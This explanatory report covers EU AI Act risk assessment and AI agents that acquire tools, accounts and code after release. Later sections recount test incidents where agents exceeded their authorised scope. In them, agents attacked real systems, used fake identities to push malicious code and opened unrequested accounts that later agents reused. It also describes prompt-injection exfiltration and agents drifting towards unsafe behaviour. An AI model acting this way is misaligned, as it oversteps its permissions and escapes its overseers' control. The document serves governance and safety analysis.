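# Risk assessment at release and AI agents that change their own capabilities in use

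## What is assessed before release, and how an agent changes afterwards

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, with little human involvement between the steps. In response to one message, a customer-service agent may read a complaint, look up the order, issue a refund and open a ticket. Risk assessment, both under the law and by developers, takes place mostly before release. It is based on the agent's stated purpose, the abilities it shows in tests and the tools listed in its documentation. But an agent can change once it is in use, so after six months it may differ from the system that was tested. The organisation that runs it may connect a new database, and some agents can install software, write programs and keep them for later use, or open accounts with outside services.

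The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has the most developed concepts for dealing with this, although lawmakers adopted it before agents came into wide use and it has no separate category for them. The European Commission takes the view, in its official answers page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are enough to cover agents, but it calls its thinking on the subject "only preliminary".

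### The parts of an agent and the parties behind it

The model at the centre of an agent is a trained network, usually a large language model, that takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot open a file or send an email. The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions, memory, tools and permissions. Developers also call this scaffolding, and *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) defines agents technically as general-purpose models with scaffolding added.

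A tool is any function, program or outside service that an agent can call, such as a web search, a database query or a payment system. Typically, the harness gives the model a list of available tools, the model outputs a request naming one, and the harness runs it and returns the result to the model as text for the next step. Adding a tool to the list gives the agent a new capability without changing the model. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) builds on this separation with a design for credit-assessment agents in which only the harness may change.

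An account is an identity with a particular service, together with the password or key that proves it. A tool lets an agent act, and the account determines whose data and money the action can reach. The same email tool can therefore reach different data and money when it logs in as the finance director than when it logs in as an intern. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that one agent may hold credentials for a customer database, email, cloud infrastructure and payments all at once. They argue that companies designed their access controls around human logins and cannot easily manage this.

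Responsibility under the Act depends on each party's role. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines the provider as the party that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation or person that uses the system under its own authority, except for private non-professional use. Agents often involve a third company, as when a bank buys a support agent from a software house that built it on a large laboratory's model. The bank is the deployer, the software house is the provider of the system, and the laboratory is the provider of the model, with separate duties of its own. Under the Commission's text of *Article 25*, a deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations. The firms that make the outside tools agents use are often neither model providers nor system providers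 under the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes this gap as perhaps the hardest part of dividing responsibility for agents.

### What a release assessment examines

A release assessment is any judgment of a system's risk made before the system is supplied or first used, whether the law requires it or the developer chooses to do it. The most formal kind in EU law is the conformity assessment, which shows that a high-risk AI system meets the AI Act's requirements. High-risk systems include those for hiring, credit scoring and border control, and many medical devices. The requirements cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

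The paperwork gives a good idea of what an assessor would look at. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* requires the provider to document, among other things:

- the system's intended purpose and version;
- how it interacts with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems;
- any third-party tools used in development, and how the provider integrated or modified them;
- the test procedures, with dated and signed reports;
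- the human oversight and cybersecurity measures;
- changes that the provider has determined in advance, and their effect on performance.

So tools do appear in the file. A separate item covers relevant changes over the system's life, but only those "made by the provider". It therefore leaves out a database that the deployer connects or a script that the agent writes.

Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Act does not require a regulator to approve a system before it is sold. The provider classifies its own system, works out which duties apply and decides whether it has met them. An external assessment is required only in limited circumstances, so for most systems nobody outside the company checks the file before sale.

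Developers of the most capable models make a different kind of release assessment, which focuses on what the model could do if people misused it or lost control of it. One example is in the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose 24 signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Signatories commit to evaluate models inside larger systems with tools and scaffolding, judge whether the risk is acceptable, and report to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. Evaluating a model with tools and scaffolding tests it as an agent, which is much better than putting single questions to a chatbot. But the provider cannot test every harness that its customers will build, and Gardhouse and colleagues write that some risks arise only in a particular combination of architecture, tools and operating environment.

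The deploying organisation may also run an assessment. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), conventional risk management calls for a full enumeration of each new activity before it goes live. Risk assessors often refuse to approve an agent with a broad range of possible actions, so the project remains an experiment. The usual solution is to narrow the agent's permitted actions until they can all be listed. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports interviews with 35 developers, 10 of whom struggled even with the first assessment of an agent's risks, including making it reflect how the agent behaves in the real world. The sample is small and does not show how common the problem is across the industry.

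The assessment, whoever performs it, applies to a recorded state of the system. This record, the assessed baseline, specifies the model, its tools, permissions and memory, and the stated purpose.

### Why the judgment comes at release

The practice of assessing risk at release comes from product safety. Nannini and colleagues place the AI Act within the New Legislative Framework, a body of EU law that governs more than 70 regulations and directives on goods such as toys, medical devices and pressure vessels. Release is the natural time to assess a product like a pressure vessel, because it is finished when it leaves the factory. An inspector can test it then, and the result stays valid until someone alters the vessel, for example by welding.

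At release, there is also one party to hold responsible, because the provider has the design and the test results, and its name is on the product. Afterwards, knowledge of the system is split between different parties. The deployer learns how people actually use the system and the model's maker knows what the latest update changed, but they don't necessarily tell each other.

Assessing an agent before release makes it possible to prevent harm by refusing to release it. *agent-risk* (2026), which proposes a method for assessing changes to agents from their logs, lists insurers, certifiers, officials who approve deployments, and courts that allocate liability as the people who need evidence before an agent acts. A live trial would instead expose users to the risk being assessed. The difficulty, which is the paper's starting point, is that the deployer keeps changing the agent.

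### The argument in four premises

Gardhouse and colleagues write that the AI Act tacitly rests on three assumptions: that one can draw a boundary around a system at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility follows clear roles. They think all of these become brittle when applied to agents. The worry behind this can be set out in steps:

1. A release assessment holds only for the system that somebody assessed.
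2. Tools and accounts are part of what makes an agent risky.
3. Agents gain tools and accounts after release.
4. Nothing reliably reopens the assessment when they do.

Therefore a release assessment can lapse without anyone noticing.

The first premise is that test results for one system do not automatically carry over to another. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, treats the EU conformity assessment as setting a baseline, after which every update raises the question of whether the system is still the same one. His example is software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. When an outbreak changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month and alters its fairness constraints and explanations. The hospital's engineers also modify it outside the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy stays stable, and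 the provider insists that nothing essential has changed, but many of the clinicians want a full re-assessment.

Whether an assessment still applies to an agent that has changed depends heavily on how strictly one reads "the system that somebody assessed". *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) reads it strictly. It proposes a digest, in effect a fingerprint of the agent's configuration, and counts any change in the digest as a substantial modification. On that reading, an assessment might stop applying within a week. A looser reading would let the assessment cover changes that the provider foresaw and tested. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes an intermediate position. It describes the earlier findings about a deployment that has since acquired new tools as incomplete, which is weaker than calling them void.

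The second premise is that risk depends on an agent's tools and accounts as well as its model, so an assessment that leaves out the tools and accounts misses part of the risk. An agent that summarises a mailbox needs permission to read it, but if it also has permission to send and delete, the same mistake by the same model can do far more damage. Nannini and colleagues use this case to argue for limiting permissions outside the model, since the model may not follow an instruction not to delete files. They also cite an exercise in which researchers attacked deployed agents that had email, persistent memory and command-line access to a computer. The agents carried out destructive actions and complied with requests from people who were not their owners.

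There is data on the third premise, at least for tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) counted public tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. The number rose from about 4,888 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, a 36-fold increase, and use is shifting towards general-purpose tools that let an agent act in open settings such as the internet. The count covers the tools available, so it does not show how many agents picked up a new tool after release. It also leaves out companies' private tools and does not measure accounts. The paper warns that such counts will stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as they need them.

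On the fourth premise, *Conformance as a Distribution* says the Act requires a new EU conformity assessment when an agent is substantially modified, which roughly means an unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. Somebody therefore has to notice the change and recognise it as substantial. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the authorities receive most of their information before a system reaches the market, when that information may be accurate. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them in use and report serious incidents, which is why the premise says "reliably" and not "ever". Outside the EU, there may be less of an assessment to reopen. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* reports that the US interagency guidance of April 2026, which replaced the older framework for banks' models, excludes generative and agentic AI.

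The conclusion is also about evidence. An agent whose assessment has lapsed may be no more dangerous than before, or even safer, but nobody has checked, and the paperwork still looks valid.

### An office assistant and five changes

In an invented example, a provider releases an assistant that does everyday office work, such as finding and summarising documents and drafting letters. It has 12 documented tools. Three bring in text from outside the company (a web search, a web-page reader and a news feed). Four read confidential data (the contracts archive, the customer file, the accounts and the minutes of internal meetings). The other five are a code sandbox, which is a closed-off space for running programs, an email tool, and three tools that format, chart and compare documents. Every email needs a person's approval, and none of the 12 tools can send anything outside the company without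 it.

The tools are sorted by the part they could play in an attack. Text from outside can contain planted instructions that redirect an agent, which is known as indirect prompt injection. An attacker could use these instructions to make the agent send confidential data through an outgoing channel. The provider tested and recorded the assistant as released, when it could read outside text and confidential data but could not send anything out except through a person.

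Over the following months, five things change.

- Change A: the assistant uses a further tool from the provider's documented catalogue, one that numbers pages. It brings in no outside text, reads no confidential data and sends nothing out.
- Change B: the deployer connects a personnel database.
- Change C: the assistant installs a software package in its code sandbox to deal with an old file format, then writes a script around it and keeps the script for next time.
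- Change D: with a manager's one-time approval, the assistant registers an account on an outside file-conversion service. From then on it may call the service unattended, and every file it converts is a file that leaves the company with no one looking.
- Change E: a manager asks the assistant to rank the applicants for a job, and it starts doing so.

In change E the software can stay the same, because only the request is new. *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, a guide for developers from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), describes a similar case in which a team connects a document summariser to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. The guide treats the result as a different use case, and advises teams to review an agent's classification whenever its purpose, data access, tools or affected users change. In that example the agent gets new data and a new task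 together. For the office assistant these are separate changes, B and E, because a company can connect the personnel database and never ask for a ranking, or paste CVs into the chat and ask for a ranking without connecting anything.

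## The ways an agent gains capability in use

All five changes make the office assistant different from the system the provider tested, but they have little else in common. The deployer's staff make some of them and the assistant makes others. To judge whether the assessed baseline still describes the agent, an assessor needs to know who made each change, what it altered and how long it will last.

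### Sorting the changes

A change can come from the provider, the deployer, the agent itself or an outside service that the agent relies on. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives examples of the first two. It comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. In one example, a retailer buys a system that screens job applications, and the vendor later replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects the system's accuracy. In a variant, the retailer's HR department uses settings supplied by the vendor to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The risk may shift even though the code and the training data stay the same.

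Changes C and D come from the agent, and none of the five comes from an outside service. Changes made by an outside service are probably the easiest to miss, because the tool keeps its name. If the file-conversion service in change D began to keep a copy of every file it received, the assistant's list of tools would look the same. CERRE describes a similar case in a hospital, where four AI systems from different vendors pass results to one another. The first estimates how risky an operation will be, and a routine update makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A ward system that uses those estimates to set its alarm thresholds may then get worse at detecting patients in trouble, although nobody has changed it.

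An agent can gain capability in use through changes to its tools, its permissions and accounts, its stored memory, the code it has written for itself, or the model's weights, which are the numbers that training sets inside the network. The AI Act's definition of an AI system mentions possible "adaptiveness after deployment", and Nannini and colleagues read this as covering not only new weights but also memory, adjustment to feedback and in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from the text it is given. None of these last three requires new weights, although people tend to think of new weights when they hear that an AI system "learns" after release.

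Some changes last for one task. If the assistant reads a style guide before it drafts a letter, the effect ends with the letter, unless the harness saves something to memory. The script in change C lasts until someone deletes it or the deployment ends. A short-lived change has less time to do damage, but an inspector who arrives a week later may find no trace of it. A provider's update to the model may reach every copy, so a bad update could affect all the customers at once, though the provider knows it made the update.

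CERRE also sorts changes by where in the system they occur, and suggests that regulators include such a typology in their guidance on the Act. It has four layers:

- **Model:** further training on different data, changes to the architecture, or the addition of a new type of input.
- **System:** new external tools, extra data sources, agent scaffolding, or revised standing instructions.
- **Safeguards:** reconfigured input and output filters, replaced guardrails, or different safety thresholds.
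- **Organisation:** changes to human oversight, to who monitors the system after release, or to the division of control between provider and deployer.

The five changes to the office assistant fall as follows.

| Change | Who makes it | What changes | How long it lasts | CERRE layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: page-numbering tool | The assistant, from the provider's catalogue | Tools | One task at a time | System |
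| B: personnel database | The deployer | Tools and permissions | The deployment | System |
| C: software package and script | The assistant | Imported and self-written code | The deployment, unless someone deletes it | System |
| D: file-conversion account | The assistant, with a manager's approval | Tools, accounts and permissions | Until someone closes the account | System and organisation |
| E: ranking applicants | A manager at the deployer | The purpose | As long as managers keep asking | None |

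Four of the five changes belong to the system layer, so that layer is too coarse to distinguish a tool that numbers pages from an account through which confidential files leave the company. Change D also belongs indirectly to the organisational layer. The rule that a person must approve every email is unchanged and still works, but files now leave by a route it does not cover, so there is less human oversight than the provider assessed. The account also gives an attacker a way to get files out without human approval, which the assistant lacked at release. Change E fits none of the layers, because CERRE treats a change of purpose separately from changes to a system's parts.

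### The same model in two harnesses

The argument about lapsed assessments depends on the premise that an agent's risk comes partly from what surrounds the model. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 provides unusually clean evidence that the surroundings affect capability. It puts an agent into unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Humans can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for that model, 62.7% and 99.9%, both published on the same day in September 2026.

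ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes down. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. The headline scores come from different reasoning-effort settings (roughly, how much the model thinks before it acts), so a fair comparison needs the full results.

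| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by about 36 points. It also lowered the cost, from about $26,000 for the 62.7% run to about $19,000 for the 99.9% run. Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at full effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made a similar claim in July about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was explaining away a low score, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra gave a similar result.

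The first harness may well have held Astra back by discarding reasoning it could have reused, in which case the second added no capability. Either way, if a provider tests a model in a harness that holds it back and a customer runs it in one that does not, the release assessment understates what the customer's agent can do. A score also means little without the name of the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage set Astra's 99.9%, from the Provider Adapter, beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness.

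This result is far from a measure of risk. The games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and nobody can lose money or data in them. ARC Prize warns that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. An agent that learns a maze quickly may be more useful to a criminal or just better at its job, and the score does not distinguish between the two. The testers also chose both harnesses, so the result does not show how often deployers make a change of this size.

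ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own programs in a sandbox. Astra built a separate set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program for navigation, then added programs to handle combat, model the patrols and check its predictions against what happened. For longer runs it produced small software libraries. ARC Prize saw no evidence that Astra tried to break out of the sandbox. Change C is the same kind of behaviour in an office, an ordinary way for a capable agent to complete a task.

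### What happens when agents make and import tools

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured safety directly, in agents that change themselves as they work. They describe an agent by four components: the model *M*, the memory *mem*, the tools *T* and the workflow *W*, which is the arrangement of steps the agent goes through. Together these make up the agent's state, θ = (*M*, *mem*, *T*, *W*). After each task, an update function *f* produces the next state:

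θᵢ₊₁ = *f*(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

Here τᵢ is the record of what the agent did in task *i*, and rᵢ is the feedback it got. Designers choose *f* to make the agent as useful as possible over a series of tasks, with usefulness usually measured by performance. Unless that measure also includes safety, an update that makes the agent better at its work but less safe counts as an improvement.

To test self-made tools, Shao and colleagues built 25 cases, each around a different kind of security flaw. The agent first received a harmless task in which it could write and save a tool. It then received a similar task in which careless use of the tool would be dangerous. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the second tasks. Rates ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also served as the judge, to 76% for GPT-4o. The figure of "over 76% of cases" in the paper's introduction is the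 worst model's rate, not the average.

On average across the models, the saved tool was flawed in 34.5% of the second tasks. In another 31%, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a check that the new situation required. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer records, using a fixed list of details such as names and phone numbers. It later used the tool on medical records and left in ages and postal codes, which someone could use to identify the patients. An inspector who assessed the tool for use on customer records when the agent wrote it might well have approved it.

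The 65.5% figure is a poor guide to how often such things happen in ordinary work, because every case contained a trap. The results also compare models with one another, rather than comparing an agent that reuses tools with one that writes fresh code each time. Some of the unsafe behaviour may therefore come from the models' ordinary carelessness with code, which a release assessment could have caught.

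Agents did worse with imported tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked agents to turn each one into a tool. The best of six models refused 7.28% of them, while GPT-4o refused 0.27%, or one sample. When agents were instructed to assess a project's safety first and refuse if it was unsafe, the best model's refusal rate rose to 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 2.7% to 68.5%. Adding this instruction to the harness made far more difference than the choice among the six models, though agents still accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects. All the samples were malicious, so these rates do not show how many harmless projects the instruction would block. The models were current in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

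The experiments on memory have a better comparison, because they test the same agent with and without memory. A coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software repairs for three rounds and saved the strategies it had learned. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% when given the saved strategies. Its weights had not changed, and nobody had planted anything harmful in its memory. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%.

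Memory can also change an agent suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job lasting 100 rounds, an agent behaved steadily until about round 60 and then became much less safe. Using the logs, Shao and colleagues traced the change to an unreasonable refund, which received a high rating and led the agent to associate refunds with high ratings. The test used one model and ten queries per check, so the timing means little. But a monthly review could miss a change like this for weeks.

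A change to the workflow can be even harder to detect from an agent's documentation. Shao and colleagues used a program to optimise the steps of a coding agent for performance. The resulting workflow, which generated three answers and combined them, looks harmless, but the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to favour the more detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the more harmful one. Neither a list of the agent's tools nor a list of its permissions would have revealed the change. Models that trained themselves on tasks they had generated also became less safe, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

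### Accounts and resources that nobody asked for

Shao and colleagues set their agents up to make and import tools. In the summer of 2026, two organisations found that agents had obtained accounts with outside services without being asked.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes one case in its *Incident Report* (2026). In late July, it ran 122 tests of seven models, which were asked to break into simulated computer networks and find protected data. In 10 of the tests, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

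Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, and the other two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. By subtraction, Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. The 9 runs are not independent, because AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained line of activity by one agent.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a few days earlier, on 30 July, reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In one of them, Mythos 5 tried to publish a software package as part of an attack exercise. It needed an account with a public software registry, which required an email address. It tried to get a phone number, and then the money to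 pay for one, but failed at both. It eventually got an email address another way, opened the account, though nobody had told it to, and published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more.

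The test conditions explain much of this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the models in both sets of tests were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards. AISI had intentionally given its agents internet access so that they could download what they needed. In the July incidents, Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, so they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. In both cases, the assigned task was itself an attack. Some of AISI's prompts also contained errors that led the agent to think it could not succeed within the permitted scope, and AISI had not explicitly forbidden it to use the internet against real people.

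It is unclear how far the conditions excuse the models. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to a failure of the harness and of operations than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. By September, it had identified two recurring alignment problems: a tendency to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real, and a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports further analyses of the AISI incident from October. When Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point, Mythos 5 started the attack again 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. AISI found that Mythos 5 often carried on even when told that its target was a real person with no part in the test,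 which is hard to attribute to a misconfigured network.

None of these rates can serve as an estimate for a released product. AISI's figure is 10 runs in 122, or about 8%, and Anthropic's is 6 in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate is nearly two thousand times higher, probably mainly because AISI counted runs of a single hard exercise with the internet open, while Anthropic counted every run in which the model could have obtained internet access. An office assistant does different work from the agents in either set of runs, and normally has its safeguards on. By Anthropic's own assessment, the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour in its July incidents. The rates also depend heavily on the model. In a test that OpenAI designed after an incident of its own, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the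 time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That 0% is a developer's result on its own test, and Kumari reports that AISI has seen models other than Mythos 5 carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

The incidents show that an agent can obtain accounts that appear in no documentation and that nobody chose to give it. These accounts can outlast the run that created them. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used the accounts. A record of the later agents' tools and permissions made at the start of their runs would not have included these accounts.

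## Intended purpose as the basis of risk classification

Apart from its bans, the AI Act's heaviest duties for AI systems apply to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. A program that only ranks job applicants can be high-risk, while an agent with access to a company's bank account can fall outside the category. An agent's legal class does not change just because it opens an account for itself.

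### Purpose, misuse, use and capability

Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose is the use the provider intends for it, including the setting and conditions of that use. The provider states this purpose in the instructions, the sales and promotional materials and the technical documentation, before anyone has used the system.

Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from foreseeable interaction with other systems. It requires no bad intent. For example, a recruiter in a hurry misuses a letter-drafting tool in this sense if they paste in CVs and ask which applicant looks best.

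Actual use is what people do with the system, and capability is what the system could do if someone asked. For the office assistant, all of these differ. Its provider intends it for everyday office work. Its model could probably have ranked job applicants on the day of release, but ranking became part of its actual use only with change E. Whether ranking was foreseeable misuse is debatable, though a provider that sells an office assistant to companies with HR departments would struggle to argue that it couldn't have expected this use.

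An AI system's risk class depends on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the fullest official reading of the rules. The provider has to judge the intended use before it supplies the system, and the Commission adds that a system need not be in use to count as high-risk. Capability alone does not make a system high-risk. For instance, software for choosing between tender offers does not become high-risk merely because it could in theory evaluate a self-employed bidder.

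Under this test, changes A to D do not affect the office assistant's risk class. Change B gives it access to personnel records, which makes some high-risk uses easier, but none of them becomes its intended purpose. After change D, it can send confidential files to an outside service without human review, but it is still doing office work. The rule that a person must approve every email has no direct effect on the class either, because in the European Commission's view human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose. The rule matters only as evidence that a task is minor enough for an exemption.

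Purpose is a sensible guide to the risk of harms that come from a decision about a person. If a hiring program wrongly puts an applicant at the bottom of the list, the applicant loses the same job whether or not the program can also send email. Leaks, fraud and sabotage depend much more on what the agent can access, so purpose predicts them poorly.

### How a provider classifies a system

A system can be high-risk by either of two routes. The product-safety route, in Article 6(1), covers an AI system that is itself a product under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Such products include medical devices, toys and lifts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, clarified what a safety component is. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the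 term covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and AI whose failure could endanger health and safety, but not AI used only for purposes such as convenience, user assistance or quality control. An office assistant would not normally be high-risk under Article 6(1).

Article 6(2) is the relevant route for change E. It refers to Annex III, which gives a closed list of uses in each of eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. A system is therefore not high-risk merely because an HR department uses it. Point 4(a) lists recruitment and selection, including analysing and filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

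A provider whose system matches a use in Annex III can still exempt it under Article 6(3) if the system is meant to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents;
- improve the result of a finished human activity, such as a text that a person has drafted;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
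- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly, but a system that meets one of them needs no further test of whether it is dangerous. The exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people, that is, automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their ability to do a job.

The provider makes all these judgments itself. To claim an exemption, it has to document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. The national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can ask for this documentation at any time. They can also re-examine the classification under Article 80, and they can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The European Commission's description of this self-assessment does not include a step for repeating it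 when customers begin to use the system differently.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet because Regulation 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Mondaq gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that these dates are fixed, although lawmakers had considered tying the start to the publication of technical standards.

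Legal 500 also describes a transitional rule that could matter a great deal for agents. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though separate rules apply to systems meant for public authorities. Change E alters the system's purpose but not its design. If the office assistant goes on sale in 2026 and a manager first asks it for a ranking in 2028, the deployer might argue that the Act never applies to it. An authority could answer that the company has put a new high-risk system into service.

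### What the draft guidelines add for agents

The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final version by early October. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Companies and national authorities will probably follow them anyway because they have no better guidance.

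Many agents have no single purpose. Under the draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat the intended purpose as including those uses, which makes the system high-risk from the start. This applies particularly where the high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

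Capability and foreseeability therefore do matter, at least for general-purpose systems. This is hard to reconcile with another paragraph of the draft, where the Commission notes that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. The two paragraphs are consistent only if the provider's silence counts as a kind of intention. That may be a fair reading when a company advertises an agent for any office task, but a court could find that it goes beyond the wording of Article 3(12).

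A provider cannot avoid high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote them. The European Commission wants any limits on use to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. For example, an AI office assistant would be high-risk if its terms forbade recruitment but its promotional video showed it picking the best of five applicants.

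Under the draft, the European Commission would assess a system made of several parts as a single system. Otherwise, a provider could split a hiring system into separate modules that read CVs, extract skills and sort the results, then claim an exemption for each. The draft extends this rule to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Parts that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to the decision can keep their exemption.

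This is a sound answer to splitting, but it helps less with an agent that changes in use. The provider can assess only the combination it knows about, and the test still depends on an intended high-risk purpose. If the deployer later connects the assistant to a recruitment platform, the combination is new, and someone has to decide whose intention counts.

### When a manager asks for a ranking

Annex III clearly covers the ranking in change E. The European Commission reads "evaluate candidates" broadly, so the ranking only has to influence the decision appreciably, for example by putting some applications ahead of others. It need not determine who gets the job. No exemption seems to fit, because ranking people is more than a procedural or preparatory task, and judging someone's suitability from a CV is very likely profiling. The manager's promise to read every CV afterwards makes no difference.

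Identifying the provider is harder. If the assistant's maker marketed it for any office task without excluding recruitment, then on the Commission's reading it was high-risk at release, the maker should have carried out a conformity assessment, and the manager's company is only a deployer. If the maker limited the purpose properly, the assistant was not high-risk, and Article 25(1)(c) becomes relevant. Under that provision, a party takes on the provider's obligations if it modifies the intended purpose of a system that is already on the market, and has not been classified as high-risk, in such a way that the system becomes high-risk.

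CERRE gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool takes a job description and a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider because it changed the system's purpose, even though it did not modify the underlying system.

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a law-firm commentary on the draft, takes the view that using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose can be enough to make a company a provider. On this reading, the manager's company in change E could become a provider when the ranking starts, even though the manager only used software that another company wrote. The manager's company would then need to prepare technical documentation, assess and declare conformity, affix the CE mark and register the system.

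Article 3(12) ties the intended purpose to what the provider has stated in its materials, and a request typed into a chat window does not change those materials. Yet Article 25(1)(c) can apply only if a deployer's own decision can give the system a new purpose, and the Act does not specify how firm that decision must be. The broad reading is more convincing for a company's settled practice than for a single request from one manager, which may be against company policy. If unwritten practices did not count, a company could avoid the rule by never writing its practice down. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the point.

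### When staff only summarise CVs

If the staff ask for summaries and do the ranking themselves, the risk classification depends on what the summaries contain. The European Commission gives several examples from recruitment that help to distinguish these cases.

| What the system does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Shows an applicant's unaltered employment history | May fall outside Annex III |
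| Sorts degrees into standard categories without weighing them | May be exempt |
| Organises the information in CVs into a searchable database | Exempt |
| Checks an applicant's professional accreditation against an official register | Exempt |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt |
| Produces competence profiles that affect who is shortlisted | High-risk |
| Scores or ranks applicants | High-risk |

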